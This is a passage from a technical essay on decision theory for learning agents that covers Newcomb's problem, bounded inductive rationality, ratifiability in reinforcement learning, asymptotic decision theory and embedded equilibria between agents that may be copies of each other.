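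His example shows why the assumption seems necessary. An agent repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, $10 or nothing in the opaque box, and a perfect Predictor. It considers two hypotheses. On the physical causality hypothesis, the contents of the opaque box don't depend on the choice, so with p for the agent's probability of taking one box:

c(one box) = $10 × p

c(both boxes) = $1 + $10 × p

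On the logical causality hypothesis, taking one box brings $10 and taking both brings $1, whatever p is.

| p | Action | Physical hypothesis | Logical hypothesis | Payoff when the agent takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | One box | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Near 0 | Both boxes | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| 50% | One box | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| 50% | Both boxes | $6 | $1 | $1 |

An agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis is usually almost certain that it will take both boxes. Both hypotheses then predict the same payoff for the action it takes, so it learns nothing from the round.

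The logical hypothesis does better in rounds near 50%, where it is right about either action and the physical hypothesis is wrong by $5. But if the physical hypothesis sets the prices in a market like a logical inductor's, a trader who believes the logical hypothesis faces the same obstacle as in matching pennies. Suppose the trader buys a share in the payoff of one box at $5 and sells a share in the payoff of both boxes at $6. If the agent takes one box and gets $10, the trader gains $5 on the first share. But the price of the second share rises to $11, which is what taking both boxes would have brought according to the physical hypothesis, so the trader loses $5 on it. The gain and the loss also cancel if the agent takes both boxes.

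The agent can therefore keep believing the physical hypothesis. Demski hasn't ruled out that a cleverer trader could profit, which he lists as an open question. Under the restrictive theory he hopes to build, bets on the untaken action would lapse. The trader would then keep $5 from every such round and gain influence over the prices, until the agent valued one box at $10 and took it.

More experiments of the same kind wouldn't help the permissive agent. After a thousand rounds, its record contains only "one box, $10" and "both boxes, $1". Both hypotheses fit that record, because they differ only on what the other action would have earned in each round. Demski's permissive agent can eliminate every hypothesis that conflicts with its record, but it has to choose among the rest by how plausible it finds them, and on the permissive view no agent could do better.

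Eisenstat once defended the permissive agent's attitude. Suppose the agent takes one box only as an experiment, and believes that the Predictor rewards experiments with $10 but would leave the box empty if the agent took one box for its own sake. Its successful trials then give it no reason to make a habit of taking one box. Demski agrees that nobody could learn in such a world, but he doesn't think this possibility justifies a learning rule that favours the physical hypothesis forever. He wants an agent to learn what a $10 bill is worth by picking it up a few times, and an agent that can always explain away its trials might not learn this.

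This objection to the permissive learning rule is a good one, but it doesn't rest on what was found in the boxes. An agent would learn different lessons from the same record under the two theories because they have different rules for settling bets on untaken actions, and the dispute over counterfactuals was already about that difference. A human who gave the agent feedback on untaken actions would face the same difficulty, since she would have to decide whether taking both boxes would have brought $11 or $1.

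### Promises and tests

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer avoid the problem in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* by giving untaken options no payoff at all. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round t it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses about how to choose, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

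1. *No overestimation.* The average of (estimate − r_t) over the first T rounds tends to zero or less as T grows.
2. *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The first condition resembles the ban on systematic correction, except that it allows estimates to be too low. On its own, it doesn't restrict choice. An agent can take the $5 bill in every round, estimate $5 and never overestimate. The condition also allows poor estimates. In one of the paper's examples, an option pays 1 or 0 according to a remote binary digit of π. An agent that always chooses this option can satisfy the condition by alternating between estimates of 0 and 1, because these average 1/2, as the digits appear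 to.

Coverage rules out the first of these agents. Count the $10 bill as a reward of 1 and the $5 bill as 0.5, and consider the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1". This expected reward exceeds the agent's estimate of 0.5 in every round, so the agent has to test the hypothesis. Every test gives a reward of exactly 1, so the shortfall stays at zero and the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. Its estimate must therefore rise to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Because the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also rise to 1, which requires taking the $10 almost always.

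A simpler method would drop the promises and follow the hypothesis with the highest average reward. This fails if the agent tests different hypotheses in different kinds of rounds. Suppose some rounds offer a choice between 0.2 and 0.4 and others between 0.6 and 0.9. An agent that tests "take the larger number" only in the poorer rounds records an average of 0.4. If it tests "take the smaller number" only in the richer rounds, it records an average of 0.6 and prefers the worse hypothesis. With promises, "take the larger number" can promise 0.4 in the poorer rounds and 0.9 in the richer ones, and the agent receives the promised reward in both.

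Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer show how to build such an agent. In each round the hypotheses bid for control of the choice. A hypothesis can't bid more than the reward it promises or the money it has. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, and every hypothesis gets a small allowance, so that a poor one can eventually afford another test. The allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent's overestimation small. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If it had no more time than they do, one of them could work out what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else, promise a reward of 1, and never be tested.

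### What such an agent learns

The first main theorem about behaviour says that if one option in each round guarantees a reward of at least L_t, and an efficient program can identify that option and calculate L_t, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L_t. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer interpret this as protection against Dutch books in the limit, since an agent that can decline a bet and keep its money will on average end up with at least that much. It can still lose money in any finite number of rounds. By a second theorem, if an option's rewards look random to the agent with mean μ, as the binary digits of π might, the agent's average reward is at least μ. When the agent chooses between a digit and a fixed reward, it learns to take the fixed reward if that reward is above 1/2 and the digit if it is below. In ordinary Bayesian theory, the only recommendation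 is to calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice.

The first theorem implies that these agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. With a perfect Predictor, one box pays $1,000,000 every time the agent takes it, so the agent must average at least that much. A rival hypothesis could recommend both boxes and promise $1,001,000, but the agent would receive $1,000,000 less than promised in every test.

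That conclusion requires a Predictor that foresees the tests. Suppose the Predictor forecasts only the agent's usual behaviour, and the agent usually takes one box. The rival's recommendation to take both boxes then brings the promised $1,001,000 in every test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and has to stop usually taking one box. The theory agrees with EDT in the standard cases, but like forced exploration, it depends on what the Predictor foresees.

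Researchers who study repeated choice often use a different standard, *regret*, which measures how much more the agent would have earned from some other option. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer use a version of Newcomb's problem to show that low regret can mean low reward. Let p be the agent's probability of taking one box. One box pays 1/4 + p/2 on average, and both boxes pay p/4 more than that. Then:

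average reward = 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4

regret for not always taking both = p²/4

An agent that always takes one box earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while an agent that always takes both earns 1/4 and has no regret. An agent minimises regret by making the action it didn't take look as unattractive as possible, and here it does that by earning less. A defender of CDT can answer that regret correctly measures what each choice gave up, given the contents of the boxes. But if the purpose of learning is to earn more, the lower earnings are a strong reason not to define rational learning by regret.

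The theory also offers no protection against traps, because it evaluates each choice only by that round's reward and its standard of rationality applies only in the limit. The auction works for any sequence of rewards, including one that is zero from the second round on, so an agent that destroyed everything in the first round could still count as rational. Under Demski's conjecture, an agent can at least refuse an experiment that looks too dangerous, whereas under bounded inductive rationality a designer has to exclude such options.

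### When two such agents meet

A third theorem covers games in which two of these agents play each other repeatedly, each trying only to maximise its reward in the current round. In the long run, each player averages at least the amount it could guarantee itself by always making the same move, whatever the other does. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern.

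In a prisoner's dilemma, let mutual cooperation pay each player 0.75 and mutual betrayal 0.25, and let a lone betrayer get 1 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.25 by always betraying. The theorem then permits play arbitrarily close to any of these patterns:

| Long-run pattern | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
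| Both cooperate in half the rounds; only player 2 cooperates in the rest | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Both betray in 99% of rounds and cooperate in 1% | 0.255 | 0.255 |

In the proof, cooperation is possible because the players share a schedule that determines when tests take place. In most rounds they follow the agreed pattern. In occasional test rounds, one player tries each of its moves while the other makes the most damaging reply. Suppose both players cooperate in ordinary rounds and estimate a reward of 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends betrayal is tested only if its promised reward is above 0.5. But the other player also betrays during the test, so betrayal earns only 0.25. The hypothesis therefore fails every test, and the players keep cooperating.

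The authors find this attractive because regret-minimising learners always end up betraying each other in this game. But the theorem shows only that each pattern is possible, not how likely it is. A player in the second row keeps cooperating for 0.375 although a fairer pattern exists, and that player breaks neither condition. The tests are also unrepresentative, as exploration often is. They show what betrayal earns when the other player retaliates in the same round, but in an ordinary round the other player cooperates. A causal reasoner would say that betraying in an ordinary round would have earned 1, and no test in the schedule contradicts this.

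*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* achieves cooperation in a different way, using Bayesian learners that predict their own actions as well as their observations. These learners can reason about others that run similar algorithms, so they can cooperate in some ways that learners that treat themselves as separate from their environment can't.

### Learning a value for each action

One common kind of reinforcement learner estimates the value of each action in each situation and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues ask what happens to such learners when rewards depend on both the agent's action and its policy, which is the probability it gives to each action. They call such an environment a *Newcomblike decision process*. Their example is a self-driving car that chooses at random between careful and aggressive driving. While other drivers don't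 know which to expect, careful driving may turn out best. But once many cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than it seemed when the car was choosing at random.

They prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate for every action, and it comes to take only the actions that look best, then any policy it settles on is ratifiable. This is why exploration led such a learner to take both boxes in their version of Newcomb's problem and get half the reward it would have got by always taking one. If an agent knows its own policy, the values it learns are its conditional expectations, so it meets the agreement requirement and still does badly.

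The loss can be far worse than that. In another of their examples, the first action always pays 1 more than the second, but both payoffs drop steeply as the policy moves away from even odds. With x for the probability of the first action:

payoff of the first action = 1 − 100(x − 0.5)²

payoff of the second action = −100(x − 0.5)²

The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.5 per round. But a learner with accurate value estimates rates the first action higher, so it takes that action more and more often. It can settle only at x = 1, where it always takes the first action and earns −24 per round, even though all its value estimates are correct.

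Ratifiability doesn't always select a single policy either. Suppose an agent plays a game against an opponent who draws actions from the same policy. Both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing a is ratifiable, and so is always choosing b, because a yields 0 against an opponent who never chooses it. Choosing a with probability 1/3 is ratifiable too. A learner's starting point and chance determine which of these policies it reaches.

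Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In a version of Death in Damascus where surviving is worth 10 and Death predicts the man's probabilities rather than his final act, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. This is also the best policy, and it earns 5 on average. A learner that picks whichever city looks better, except for occasional random exploration, never chooses with even odds, so it can't converge. Death usually waits in the city the learner favours, so the other city soon looks better, and the learner switches back and forth forever. If it explores 1% of the time, it earns about 0.2 per round.

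Learners that raise each action's probability smoothly with its estimated value can do better. In a version of the problem where dying in one of the cities gives a reward of 5 instead of 0, simulated learners reliably found the best policy, provided they strengthened their preference for higher-valued actions slowly enough. But such learners can fail on a three-action problem where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. The learner's own updates push it away from that policy whenever it gets close, and a proof shows that its policy almost surely never converges.

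Even the long-run share of rounds in which a learner takes each action may never settle. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10, against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, learners moved from one favourite action to the next in ever longer cycles. The researchers who ran the simulations suspect that these shares never converge, but haven't proved it. They have proved that if the shares converge, every action with a positive share must give the same reward as the others when the agent takes only that action. In Death in Damascus both cities meet this condition, because someone who always goes to the same city gets a reward of zero in either one.

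### Retraining in a world that reacts

Much the same difficulty arises in performative reinforcement learning, where a designer trains a policy and deploys it, the environment changes in response, and the designer retrains on the changed environment. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best policy for the environment it brings about. A policy is *performatively optimal* if it earns the most reward when its effect on the environment is taken into account. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is stable and taking one box is optimal.

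Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, prove that a form of repeated retraining converges to a stable policy. This avoids the endless cycling that Bell and colleagues found. But *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a stable policy can be suboptimal, because each round of retraining ignores how the environment would respond to a new policy. The paper proposes a method that aims directly at the optimal policy. According to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), convergence to an optimal policy needs special regularity conditions, and stability in a suitably mixed sense is easier to reach.

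Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent also compares policies directly, and it takes one box whenever the predictor is accurate enough. But the experimenters gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An agent without that information would first have to learn how its environment responds to policies it has never followed, which it may not be able to do by trying single actions under its current policy.

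## What must be assumed about copies and predictors?

An environment can respond to an agent's policy because it contains a predictor, a copy of the agent, or something that merely resembles the agent. To work out what would happen if it acted differently, the agent has to decide which of these would have been different too.

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent. The table gives the agent's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

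| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose also that both players cooperate and that the agent is certain of this. Let p be the probability that the other player's action would have changed if the agent's had. Then:

c(cooperate) = 3

c(defect) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

Cooperation is stable if p is at least 1/2, because defecting then looks no better. If both players defect, switching to cooperation is worth 3p and continuing to defect is worth 1, so defection is stable if p is at most 1/3. An agent with p = 0.4 can't settle on either.

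The agreement requirement determines p only while the agent is unsure of its own action. If its world model gives a 90% chance that the other player will match whatever it does, then e(cooperate) = 2.7 and e(defect) = 1.4, so it cooperates. Once it is certain to cooperate, e(defect) is undefined and p can be any number. A thousand rounds of mutual cooperation fit p = 0 and p = 1 equally well. If the players sometimes defect by accident, p will seem to be 0 when their accidents are independent and 1 when they use the same random numbers. (The same ambiguity arose for a Predictor that might or might not foresee random switches.)

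### The same calculation in two places

*Functional Decision Theory* offers a rule for choosing p. It treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, so supposing a different decision means supposing that the function has a different output. Everything else that calculates the function then changes too. Proponents call this connection "subjunctive dependence". It can hold without causation, as when two calculators working on the same sum show the same answer. For an exact copy, p is 1, so defecting is worth 1 and the agent cooperates. Under ordinary causal reasoning, only the agent's own action changes, so p is 0 and defecting is worth 5.

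A good argument for p = 1 is that the same program with the same input can't produce two different outputs, so a world where one copy defects and the other cooperates is mathematically impossible. But if the program's output is "cooperate", a world where both copies defect is impossible too. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* objects that, strictly speaking, it makes no sense to ask what the world would be like if a function had an output it doesn't have. A defender can reply that supposing both copies defect at least keeps the general rule that identical calculations have identical results, and gives up only one particular result. Preferring to keep the general rule is sensible, but consistency doesn't require it, because two copies that both use p = 0 will defect and each will get the payoff of 1 it expected.

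The rule is harder to apply to players that are only similar. Two programs might share a planning module but use different code to estimate payoffs. If the relevant function is the whole program, p is 0, and if it is the planning module, p may be close to 1. An agent could assign a probability to the two programs performing the same calculation, and assume that otherwise the other player would keep cooperating. Defecting is then worth 2.6 if this probability is 60% and 3.4 if it is 40%, so cooperation is stable only in the first case. The theory doesn't include a method for setting this probability.

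How the agent learns about the other player can also matter. If both are going to cooperate, then "the other player will cooperate" and "the other player will do what you do" are both true, but an agent that relies on the first will expect 5 from defecting, while an agent that relies on the second will expect 1. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes a similar game in which one player hears the first kind of fact and the other hears the second, so only one of them regards the two decisions as connected. The essay concludes that these counterfactuals are more about what an agent knows than about the world.

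### Doing without impossible worlds

*Counterfactual nonrealism* is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, only the agent's uncertainty before it acts. Before it knows what it will do, an agent that knows it faces an exact copy can prove that if it defects, both players defect and it gets 1, and that if it cooperates, both cooperate and it gets 3. Because the proof comes before the agent knows its action, it doesn't have to imagine its program producing an output it doesn't actually produce.

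This gives p = 1 and assumes only that the players are copies. But the proofs help only while the agent is undecided. Once it can prove that it will cooperate, it can prove any statement that begins "if I defect", including that it would get 5 and that it would get 0. An observer with more computing time may already be able to prove that the agent will cooperate. If so, the observer can't use the agent's own reasons to judge whether it chose well. If the other player is similar but not a copy, the agent may be unable to prove anything useful about it. The agent could use conditional probabilities instead of proofs, but this is EDT, and p then comes from the agent's world model. Spurious proofs also remain a danger, so the agent may need something like Nesov's rule, which the troll under the bridge can punish.

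Another proposal lets the agent's source code vary with its policy. Suppose the agent reads its own code, program A, and then cooperates. No single program can follow two different policies, so if the agent had defected after reading its code, it would have been running and reading a different program, B. The counterfactual also changes the past, because the programmers must have written B instead of A. Nothing in this alternative world is mathematically impossible, and a proof that A cooperates doesn't prevent the agent from considering what would happen if it defected.

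What the other player would have done in that case depends on how both programs came about. If a company wrote one program and installed it twice, a change to that program would have changed both players' code, and p is 1. If the company trained each copy separately after installing it, the agent's code could have been different without any change in the other player's, and p may be close to 0. So the agent needs to know its own history and which change in that history to imagine.

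That choice can lead the agent to a worse action. A program that has learned over many rounds to cooperate might have defected only in a very different world, perhaps one where defecting pays 100. If the agent evaluates defecting by looking at that world, it may defect here and get much less. A defender of the proposal can correctly reply that it is even stranger to imagine a payoff-maximising program choosing an obviously worse action, but the agent still needs a way to tell which alternative programs are close enough to its own to be relevant.

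*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent erase information instead. The agent temporarily forgets what it is going to do, along with anything that implies it, so that more than one possible world is consistent with what it still knows. It then compares the payoffs in those worlds. The essay regards this as the method that causal counterfactuals approximate when they change an action directly and leave the past alone. The approximation usually works, but it fails when a predictor has examined the agent's past self, because a different action would then have required a different past.

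Erasing information solves the five-and-ten problem without exploration. The agent forgets that it maximises utility and remembers only that it takes the $5 with some probability, so both bills remain possible and the $10 is clearly better. The prisoner's dilemma is harder. Suppose the agent knows three things: it will cooperate, the other player will cooperate, and the two players run the same program. Forgetting only the first isn't enough, because the other two imply it. The agent has to forget one of them as well:

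| What the agent keeps | Worlds that remain | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The players run the same program | Both cooperate, or both defect | 3 | 1 |
| The other player will cooperate | Both cooperate, or only the agent defects | 3 | 5 |

Every world in the table is consistent with the information the agent keeps, but the recommended action differs between the two rows. According to the essay, the problem of counterfactuals is knowing which information to erase. It leaves general techniques for doing so to future work.

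### Testing rival counterfactuals

*Asymptotic decision theory* (ADT), a proposal for agents that use logical induction, treats the possible answers as hypotheses to test. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* calls each hypothesis an *embedder*, a function that takes a way of choosing and returns the utility that would result. An embedder therefore specifies where in the world the agent's choice has an effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, one embedder might replace both players' actions with the chosen action, while another might replace only the agent's.

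In each round, ADT does three things:

1. It applies a *reality filter*, which rejects an embedder if putting the agent itself into it gives a different expected utility from the one the agent really gets.
2. From the embedders that pass, it picks the one that promises the highest utility to an agent that makes the best choice there.
3. It makes that choice.

ADT doesn't need forced exploration, because an embedder can calculate what would happen if the agent always took a given action. This helps in Newcomb's problem when the Predictor has less computing power than the agent and can't predict random choices. In that case, exploration leads an agent to take both boxes, but an ADT agent that has learned to use the right embedder can calculate that always taking one box earns more.

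The reality filter does not always settle which embedder an agent should use against a copy of itself. The writeup's example is chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight at each other. Swerving carries a small penalty, going straight wins if the other driver swerves, and the drivers crash if both go straight. An ADT agent plays against a copy of itself and considers two embedders like those just described. Both are right about what happens when the agent itself plays, so both pass the filter. If the agent predictably relied on the embedder that changes both drivers, it would usually swerve. The other embedder would then give a higher payoff for going straight, since the opponent would usually swerve. If the agent switched to that embedder, it would keep crashing, and the first would look better again.

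The prisoner's dilemma shows the same problem in simpler numbers. Suppose the agent uses each embedder half the time, and its copy always uses the same one:

- The embedder that changes both players promises 3 for cooperating.
- The embedder that changes only the agent promises 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 for defecting.

The agent has no reason to prefer either. But when it defects, so does its copy, and each gets 1. The agent therefore averages (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, although both embedders predict 3.

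Earlier discussions attributed the problem to a different embedder, which *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* calls "Spoofer". In Spoofer, the opponent is an ADT agent that believes it is playing against whatever choice the agent puts in. If the agent puts in "go straight", the opponent swerves. According to the writeup, an agent relying on Spoofer would keep crashing while Spoofer kept predicting success, so the reality filter would eventually reject it. The embedder that leaves the real opponent in place is more troublesome, because its predictions about the agent itself are never wrong.

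*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) repairs the theory with a second filter. It compares the utility an embedder gives when the agent puts an action into it with the utility it gives when the agent puts itself in and conditions on having taken that action. The filter multiplies the difference by the probability that the agent will use the embedder, and requires the product to shrink towards zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, the embedder that changes only the agent assigns defecting a utility of 3, but the agent gets 1 whenever it defects. The difference is 2 and the probability is 0.5, so the product is 1 and this embedder fails. The embedder that changes both players assigns cooperating a utility of 3, and the agent gets 3 whenever it cooperates, so this embedder passes and the agent cooperates.

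The second filter is a form of the agreement requirement. Its product closely resembles P(a) × |c(a) − e(a)|, the limit on what Demski's bookie could take from an agent. Here consistency exposes a mistaken belief about copies, but only while the agent acts on that belief. If the agent were certain never to use the mistaken embedder, the product would be zero and the embedder would pass again. Multiplying by the probability is still necessary. If the agent trusted its conditional expectations without it, a wealthy trader could bet that an embedder would turn out badly, the agent would avoid that embedder, and the market would cancel the bets, so the trader could repeat this forever without losing anything.

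The essay proves that, with the second filter, the agent's average earnings eventually fall short of those of an agent that optimises for the true embedder by an amount that tends to zero. The theorem covers a finite list of embedders and has four conditions:

- The agent's estimates of the true utility are correct on average in the long run.
- So are its estimates of what the optimising agent would earn.
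- The true embedder passes the reality filter.
- The true embedder also passes the second filter.

The assumption about copies enters through the fourth condition. The essay concedes that this condition doesn't hold automatically, although it seems to hold in the known examples if we count as true an equally accurate embedder in which the agent's action changes its opponent's. It can fail when a predictor targets one particular agent. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to leave behind, and the agent values the look of one box at $10. An embedder that holds the prediction fixed assigns each box a value of about $500, but the agent gets only about $5 on average. An embedder that changes the prediction along with the choice gives the right values for this agent, $0 for the plain box and $10 for the attractive one.

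The list must also be finite because ADT is optimistic. Suppose a button gives electric shocks, and an infinite list contains an embedder for every possible number of shocks before the button starts giving rewards. After each shock, some embedder that still fits the record predicts that the next press will bring a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

### Learning that the other player may be a copy

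The self-predicting learners in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* don't use separate embedders. Each learner has a prior over whole universes, each of which includes its own policy, and chooses by conditional expectation. Because the learner is uncertain which universe it is in, its action can be evidence about another player, even though the two players act independently in each round in every universe it considers.

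The paper justifies choosing by conditional expectation on the grounds that it allows cooperation that causal reasoning rules out and that it suits current machine-learning models, which predict by conditioning. Because the rule was chosen partly for allowing cooperation, the resulting cooperation is not independent evidence that the rule is right.

In the paper's main example, two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. They have the same prior and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move, but neither knows in advance that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability α to their policies being identical, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from its prior over policies.

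Let m be the probability that one policy drawn from this prior would have made the moves seen so far. If the players are copies, the record has probability m, because one draw explains both sequences of moves. If they are unrelated, it has probability m². The agent's current probability that they are copies is therefore:

β = αm / (αm + (1 − α)m²) = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

As the players keep matching, m tends to fall and β rises. Let r be the probability that an unrelated player would cooperate in this round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

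e(cooperate) = 3 × (β + (1 − β)r)

e(defect) = 1 + 4 × (1 − β)r

Cooperating is better if β is above (1 + r) / (3 + r). This threshold is 1/3 if an unrelated player would certainly defect and 1/2 if it would certainly cooperate. These values match the limits on p found earlier.

Suppose α is 10%. At the start m is 100% and β is 10%, so both players defect. If m falls to 10%, β rises to 53%. Both players then cooperate and keep cooperating, because further matching moves never lower β. If instead half the prior belongs to policies that always defect against a defector, m never falls below 50%, β never exceeds about 18%, and both players defect forever. The paper proves that both outcomes are possible with its own payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the threshold is always 50%.

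In either case, the agents come to predict each other correctly and satisfy the agreement requirement throughout. Whether they cooperate depends on their priors. The paper argues for a high α because simpler universes deserve more weight. If a program takes n bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes roughly n bits, while one with two unrelated programs of that size takes 2n. A prior based on description length therefore gives the first universe about 2ⁿ times as much weight as the second. But the second player could be running any of up to 2ⁿ other programs of the same size, and the universes containing them may together have about as much weight as the universe with two copies. Simplicity is a reason to take copies seriously, but it doesn't show that α should be close to 1.

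The paper also proves that a prior that connects the agent's policy with its environment predicts at least as well, on average, as one that treats the two as independent. But this average uses the connected prior's own weights, so it won't persuade someone who started with different weights. An agent whose prior treats all the policies as independent breaks no rule of probability. Such agents eventually play approximately a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy, and in this game they defect.

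### Beliefs that play never contradicts

To describe what such agents eventually do, the paper defines a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. It consists of a policy and a world model for each player, and it has two conditions:

1. Each player's policy has the highest value according to that player's own conditional expectations.
2. Each player's world model gives the correct probabilities for everything that can happen under the policies the players follow.

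Each world model also needs conditional expectations for actions it gives probability zero. The paper gets these from the limit of a sequence of models that give every action positive probability, much as Taylor did with her oracles.

The limits can produce any value of p. Suppose each model in the series gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation, pε to mutual defection and (1 − p)ε to the agent defecting alone. Given that the agent defects, the other player defects with probability p. As ε goes to 0, mutual cooperation becomes certain, but p does not change. The paper's own example uses p = 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a subjective embedded equilibrium if both players believe p is at least 1/2, and mutual defection is one if both believe p is at most 1/3.

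The paper proves that its agents eventually come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of this kind in infinitely repeated games where everyone sees every move. Each agent's prior must give every possible history a positive probability and include the true universe, which contains the agent itself. The second condition is difficult to meet because adding one agent's policy to another agent's hypotheses can change what the other agent does. Much of the paper constructs classes of universes that avoid this regress. Meeting both conditions ensures that agents accurately predict what will happen, but it doesn't determine the value of p for a defection that won't happen.

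### A distribution over allowed universes

The paper then adds the missing assumption explicitly. It specifies a set of allowed universes, which respect whatever relations hold between the players, and a *dependency distribution*, q, which gives each allowed universe a positive probability. Averaging over these universes must give every possible history some probability. Let v be the true distribution of what one player does and observes. The paper mixes the two:

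(1 − ε)v + εq, with ε shrinking to zero

In the limit, this uses v for any action the player might really take and q for any action that v gives probability zero. An *embedded equilibrium* is a set of policies that produces an allowed universe and gives each player the highest expected utility when the player evaluates its options this way.

With q specified, p has one value. When both players cooperate:

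p = q(both defect) / [q(both defect) + q(only the agent defects)]

Here are three possible distributions, with illustrative figures:

| Distribution q | Both cooperate | Only the agent defects | Only the other defects | Both defect | p | c(defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The players usually match | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Independent, each cooperates half the time | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
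| Independent, each cooperates 80% of the time | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium with the first distribution, only just with the second, and not with the third.

The second and third rows show that q does more than describe similarity. In both, the players are independent but p is nonzero. When the agent considers defecting, it concludes that it must not be in the true universe, so it also sets aside its knowledge that the other player cooperates. The paper presents this as the right way for an embedded agent to think about an action it won't take. A causal theorist would object that the agent has no reason to set aside good evidence about the other player. The distribution q gives the causal answer only if it holds the other player's actual policy fixed, which makes p zero. The paper notes that every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium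 for a distribution of this sort.

Giving the players a common signal doesn't have the same effect. In a *correlated equilibrium*, each player acts on private advice from a shared source, such as a mediator. A player that ignores advice to cooperate still expects the other player to follow the advice it received, so the first player expects to do better by defecting.

The dependency distribution comes from outside the agents' reasoning. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, nature may impose the relations between players, as with genetic kinship, or a designer may, for instance by having a program play against itself. The paper also assumes that the players know q, each other's policies, and the environment. In self-play, a designer has a clear reason to allow only universes where both players run the same program. For two programs that different companies trained on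 overlapping data, someone would have to estimate how correlated their choices are, and the definition provides no method for doing so.

### When private beliefs are enough

Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, since each player can adopt the beliefs given by q. But the paper proves that some subjective embedded equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces.

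Players can be in equilibrium even when no single distribution q supports all their beliefs. Matching pennies with an option to stay out is an example. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets -1. A player who plays while the other stays out also gets 1, and both get 0 if neither plays. Suppose both stay out because player 1 believes the coins would differ if it played, and player 2 believes they would match if it played. Neither ever tests its belief, so this is a subjective embedded equilibrium. But under a shared q, player 1 would stay out only if differing coins were more likely than matching ones, and player 2 would stay out only if they were less likely.

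The paper's theorem linking the two kinds of equilibrium applies to infinitely repeated games where everyone sees every move. It assumes that:

- each player's prior gives positive weight to the true universe;
- each player's world model gives every possible history a positive probability;
- each player always follows the best policy according to its conditional expectations;
- all players start with the same distribution over universes.

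Then, for any small number ε, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players' future behaviour is within ε of that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player expects to gain more than ε by switching policies.

The first three assumptions are enough for a subjective equilibrium, so anything stronger depends on the fourth. It replaces a distribution imposed from outside with a prior that all the agents happen to share. This is reasonable for copies of one program, like the two agents who learned to cooperate, but harder to justify for agents with different designers. In one of the paper's constructions, the agents share a prior automatically because they all consult the same idealised predictor, but they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, so they can't always find the best policy the theorem requires. The paper's other construction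 allows unlimited planning, but the agents' priors can differ.

Outside repeated games with known payoffs, an agent may also have to learn what rewards its actions bring. Its beliefs about copies are then hard to distinguish from beliefs about causes. The paper describes an agent that keeps its policy separate from its environment but suspects that the environment copies its moves. If it gives this hypothesis enough prior weight, it learns to cooperate with its twin, just as the embedded agent does. The first agent thinks defecting would cause the other player to defect, whereas the embedded agent thinks defecting would be evidence that the other player defects. The causal belief is false, but both agents value defecting at nearly 1 and see the same moves in every round.

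Subjective equilibrium rules out very little in this wider setting. The paper proves that any combination of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Each player only has to believe that any other action would be worse, as did the agent that was certain to take a₀. The paper concludes that such agents need to explore, but leaves open how to adapt active exploration methods to agents that treat their own actions as evidence about the world.

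## Does the answer change when whole policies are compared?

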